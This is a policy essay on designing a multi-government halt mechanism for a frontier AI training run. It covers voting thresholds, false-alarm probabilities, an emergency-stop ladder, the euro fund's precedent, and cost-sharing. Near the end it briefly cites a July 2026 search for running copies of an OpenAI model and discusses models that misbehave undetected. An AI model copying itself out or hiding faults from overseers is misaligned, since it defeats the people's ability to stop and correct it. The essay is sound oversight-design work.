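| Custodians | Nine, with one vote each |
| Right to halt | One 72-hour halt each in any 90 days |
| Answering an urgent call within six hours | Probability 0.8 for each, independently |
| Raising a false alarm | Probability 2% a month for each, independently |
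| Cost of a lost day | $30 million, for a 100-day run that costs $3 billion |

A custodian that orders every halt it is allowed stops the run for three days in 90, or 3.3% of the time, at a cost of $90 million. All nine custodians in turn could stop it for 27 days, or 30% of the time. That would be a serious nuisance, but a standing veto could stop the run 100% of the time. The limit has to apply to any 90-day period rather than to each calendar quarter. Otherwise, a custodian could halt the run for the last three days of March and again for the first three days of April.

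The chance that at least *m* of the nine answer within six hours is the sum, for every *j* from *m* to 9, of

C(9, *j*) × 0.8^*j* × 0.2^(9−*j*)

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* custodians out of nine. The same formula, with 0.02 and 0.98 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, gives the chance that enough custodians raise a false alarm in the same month to stop the run.

| Custodians needed for a halt | Chance that enough answer within six hours | Chance of a false halt in a month |
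|---|---|---|
| One | Over 0.999 | 16.6% |
| Two | Over 0.999 | 1.3% |
| Five | 0.98 | Under one in a million |
| Seven | 0.74 | Under one in a million |
| Nine | 0.13 | Under one in a million |

Requiring two parties to call a halt, instead of one, removes most false halts and barely reduces availability. The 1.3% figure is slightly high because two false alarms in the same month count as a halt even if they come weeks apart.

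The figures in the middle column are too optimistic, because a government that answers may not agree. If each government that answers has a 0.8 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least five agree within six hours is 0.81, and the chance that at least seven do is 0.31.

### When failures are linked

The custodians wouldn't be independent of one another, though the calculation assumes they are. Suppose an outage cuts off all nine 5% of the time, while each still answers 80% of calls overall. The chance that at least five answer falls from 98% to 94%, so failures almost triple. Someone planning to steal the weights might well cause such an outage on purpose.

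False alarms can also have a common source. If all nine custodians rely on one monitoring tool that causes half of each one's false alarms, a two-party rule still gives a false halt in about 1.3% of months, but requiring more parties hardly helps. A three-party rule would cut the figure to 0.06% if the alarms were independent. With the shared tool, it cuts the figure only to about 1%, and requiring even more parties would not lower it further.

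Allies may also make the same mistake or vote as a bloc. Five of Forethought's nine founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. If all five believed the same mistaken report and acted as one, a two-party rule would lead to a false halt in 2.2% of months. Requiring the second signature to come from outside the first signatory's alliance would reduce this to 0.4%. If extending a halt took five votes, the five could also keep the run stopped indefinitely. If it took six, they would need to persuade one other founder.

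### A shorter first step

The clear advantage of a one-party rule is that no custodian has to persuade another before halting the run. The rule wastes a lot of time mainly because each false halt lasts 72 hours. If nine custodians each have a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, they raise 0.18 a month on average, which would waste about 13 hours. If one custodian could stop the run for only six hours, the loss would be about one hour a month, roughly the same as under a two-party, 72-hour rule.

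Custodians could therefore have a fast halt without giving any one of them a standing veto, for a loss of about two hours a month, or 0.3% of the time. Suppose there are nine custodians and a tenth party, a halt officer, who can order a stop but cannot vote on extensions. A possible ladder for them has four steps.

| Step | Who decides | How long the run stays stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Any one custodian, or the halt officer | 6 hours |
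| Short halt | A second party, from outside the first one's alliance | 72 hours in total |
| First extension | Takes effect unless five of the nine custodians object | 7 more days |
| Later extensions | Six of the nine vote in favour | Up to 30 more days each |

If each of the nine custodians could order one emergency stop in any 90 days, all nine acting in turn could stop the run for 54 hours, or 2.5% of that time. No custodian alone could keep the run stopped or keep it going.

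Even this ladder helps against a three-minute theft only if the person on duty sees the alarm and acts without first calling their government. It suits emergencies that leave at least half an hour or so to respond.

### The euro fund's emergency rule

The last two steps count each custodian equally, but the biggest investors would probably want votes in proportion to their money. The euro countries tried to combine weighted votes with speed in the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that lends to members in financial trouble, and the result is a reason to be cautious about doing the same.

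Under the European Stability Mechanism's current treaty text (2026), a single vote against a loan normally blocks it, but an abstention does not. In an emergency, 85% of the votes cast is enough to approve the loan. The European Commission and the European Central Bank must first both conclude that failure to decide urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area.

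Each member's voting share in the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) depends on how much of its capital that member holds. Germany has 26.5%, France 19.9% and Italy 17.5%. Any member with more than 15% can block a decision that needs 85%, so these three kept their vetoes while the other 18 members lost theirs. Herman Van Rompuy, then President of the European Council, nevertheless claimed that the procedure prevented individual countries from blocking decisions, according to investingLive's *Van Rompuy says individual states can't block ESM decisions* (2012).

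Absences can even create a veto. Spain's 11.6% of the votes is normally too little to block the loan, but if Germany stayed away, Spain would have 15.8% of the votes cast and could block it.

The smaller members noticed that they were giving up their veto. In Estonia, which has a quarter of one percent of the votes, the official who guards the constitution challenged the emergency rule because it could commit large sums without the Estonian parliament's involvement. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in July 2012 by ten votes to nine, as *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia* recounts. A treaty that took the veto from small custodians but left it to a large one might meet the same resistance, and it could easily lose by one vote in one of the countries.

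Let *w* be the largest member's share of the votes and *T* the share needed for a decision. That member can't pass a decision alone if *w* is less than *T*, and can't block one alone if *T* is no more than 1 − *w*. Both can hold only if *w* is less than half. For the euro fund, any threshold above 26.5% and up to 73.5% would meet both conditions when every member votes, so a two-thirds rule would have removed all three vetoes.

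In Forethought's project, the United States has 52% of the votes, so no threshold works. Votes on halts would have to count each custodian equally or cap the largest share. The United States might well refuse, since Forethought gives it a majority to make the project acceptable to it. But it could keep that majority on all other decisions, and would give up control over a halt that initially lasts six hours.

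### A halt officer and delegates on call

A worried custodian could take its evidence to the halt officer privately, which would help a small country that did not want to accuse a partner by name. If the officer is as prone to false alarms as a custodian, adding this tenth party would increase the share of months in which at least two parties raise false alarms only slightly, from 1.3% to 1.6%.

The WHO's record on Ebola suggests that an official who depends on governments may hesitate. An officer would be less likely to hesitate with a single long term, a salary that doesn't depend on the run's progress, and protection from dismissal during a halt. The officer should also stay away from the model, as does the colleague who carries out pauses in Hastings-Woodhouse's design.

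An officer also has to know whom to call. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that a system can be interrupted at many levels, from the power supply to the network and the software. The person or company with technical control at each level may be neither the developer nor the owner. Before giving an order, the officer has to work out the source of the problem, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. This would take hours during an emergency. An up-to-date list for every site, with telephone numbers, would reduce that to minutes.

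Voting speed depends more on staffing than on the threshold. If a rota of delegates raised each custodian's chance of answering within six hours from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance that seven answer in that time would rise from 0.74 to 0.99. The euro fund already requires each government to name an alternate with full power to act when its governor is absent. Delegates voting on an AI halt would need the same power at any hour, without waiting for instructions.

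Getting the message to them is the easier part. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

### Extending by silence

The ladder uses a silence procedure for its first extension because a missing answer should not restart a dangerous run. Suppose again that each custodian has a 0.8 probability of answering within six hours, and that those who answer each have a 0.8 probability of judging the danger correctly.

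| Rule for extending the halt | Run restarts during a real emergency | Halt continues after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Five must vote in favour | 19% | 0.7% |
| Takes effect unless five object | 0.7% | 19% |

The procedure shifts the higher error rate from real emergencies to false alarms, where a mistake costs seven days of computing, or $210 million. That cost is reasonable once but not every week, so later extensions need votes in favour. If all nine custodians have time to answer, both error rates fall to about 2%, so the vote should stay open for most of the 72 hours.

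### Who pays for a false halt

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the 2026 proposals for kill switches in the United States leave unclear who would activate a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that triggering a switch too aggressively could cause economic harm. His concern is for businesses that depend on released models. A halt in training interrupts no customers, so its cost is mostly idle chips and staff.

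Somebody still has to pay for a mistaken halt. If the custodian that ordered it had to pay, small countries would never order a halt. Each of Forethought's eight smaller founders would hold about 1.9% of the equity, or $56 million of a $3 billion run, and a single 72-hour halt costs $90 million. It would be better to pay from a common fund. The euro fund does something similar, since each use of its emergency rule requires a transfer into a separate reserve that covers the risks of the loan.

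After every halt, an independent panel could examine the evidence and publish as much of its report as security allows. The custodian should face no penalty for an honest mistake. If the panel found bad faith, the custodian could lose its right to act alone for a year and have to pay for the halt. The panel should judge the custodian's decision by the evidence available at the time, because a custodian that expected to be judged in hindsight would wait until it was certain.

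### Papers drafted before the crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI before a crisis. Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft of that amendment had been ready for years when a deal became politically possible. An AI agreement of this kind would have a core fixed in advance and modules to suit the crisis, and it would rely on existing means of enforcement where possible.

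Custodians could prepare the paperwork for a halt by agreeing beforehand on the text of the order, the notice of extension and the instructions to each data centre. They could then rehearse using these documents in the scenario exercises that the paper recommends. This preparation is worth doing, since a rule on circulating documents at CERN can delay an urgent decision by a week.

But the proposal is mainly about the rules that governments make after a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until a later stage of approval. For a halt, governments would have to settle those questions first, because a draft that doesn't say who must obey is of little use when they have six hours to act. Wilkinson and colleagues also concede that even a finished draft depends on political will at the time.

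Its advice on national law is more directly useful. It recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and include temporary restrictions on operations, with courts and transparency rules to prevent misuse. Each custodian would need similar powers so that the operator on its soil could lawfully obey a joint order. But in September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

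### If the host refuses to obey

A time limit makes refusal less attractive. A host that broke away on day 40 of the 100-day run with half of the chips would need another 120 days to finish alone. If it obeyed a 72-hour halt instead, the joint run would finish in 63 days. A host that only wanted the model as soon as possible would do better to wait out any halt shorter than 60 days. On the ladder, a halt could last that long only with a second 30-day extension.

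The argument fails if the host can quickly get more chips. The United States, for example, could double its share of the chips by requisitioning private ones and finish the run alone in 60 days. It would then gain a few days by ignoring even a short halt, but it would lose its partners.

The treaty can add to the consequences of ignoring a halt. A member of the euro fund that fails to pay what it owes loses its votes until it pays, and the voting thresholds adjust. A custodian that ignored a halt could likewise lose its votes automatically. If the chips ran on the expiring licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, the host would also have to defeat the chips' controls to continue the run. None of this would stop a government that had decided to take the model and accept the consequences. The ladder is for emergencies in which the host has doubts about the danger but still wants the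 partnership.

### If a custodian times a halt to hurt a rival

A competitor could not catch up by much in three days, but a halt that long could matter just before a vote on deployment or during trade talks. The treaty could reduce the temptation to misuse a halt by extending every project deadline to make up for the lost time. It could also bar a second halt on the same evidence unless a majority agrees.

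Forethought's limits on outside training leave a member with less to gain at home from a delay. An outside power has more to gain, and it might bribe or threaten a small custodian into ordering a stop. Under the ladder, that order would halt training for six hours. A 72-hour halt would require a second signature from outside the first custodian's alliance.

The damage repeated halts could do depends on the project's lead. Forethought wants the project well ahead of its competitors partly so that it has time to pause, and thinks the ability to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Losing 12 days is tolerable with a six-month lead but disastrous with a two-week lead, and every custodian would know this when someone asked for a halt.

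### If the emergency outlasts the halt

OpenAI's search for running copies of its model in July 2026 took nine days, so a 72-hour halt would have expired before it finished. The ladder allows ten days with the first extension, which would have been just enough.

After that, extending the halt takes six votes, and only five custodians might vote in favour. The treaty could make the result less abrupt. If a majority voted to extend but fell short of six, training could resume only from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began, with no outside connections and with daily tests. This would suit a model that had misbehaved in a way the staff understood, but it would be a poor safeguard if the fault had been there, undetected, since the first week.

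For that case, the default might have to change back, so that if an independent technical panel certified that a specific danger persisted, the run would stay stopped until six custodians voted to resume it. The certificate would lapse after 30 days unless the panel renewed it with fresh reasons. While the certificate remained in force, any four custodians could prolong the halt, but no government could do so alone.

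Someone who thinks a premature restart could be catastrophic should include this clause and accept the risk that four governments will abuse it, but a person more worried about sabotage, or about losing the lead to a less careful rival, would leave it out and let the halt expire. The custodians would have to settle this before training starts, because once a run has stopped, each will know which choice serves its own interests.
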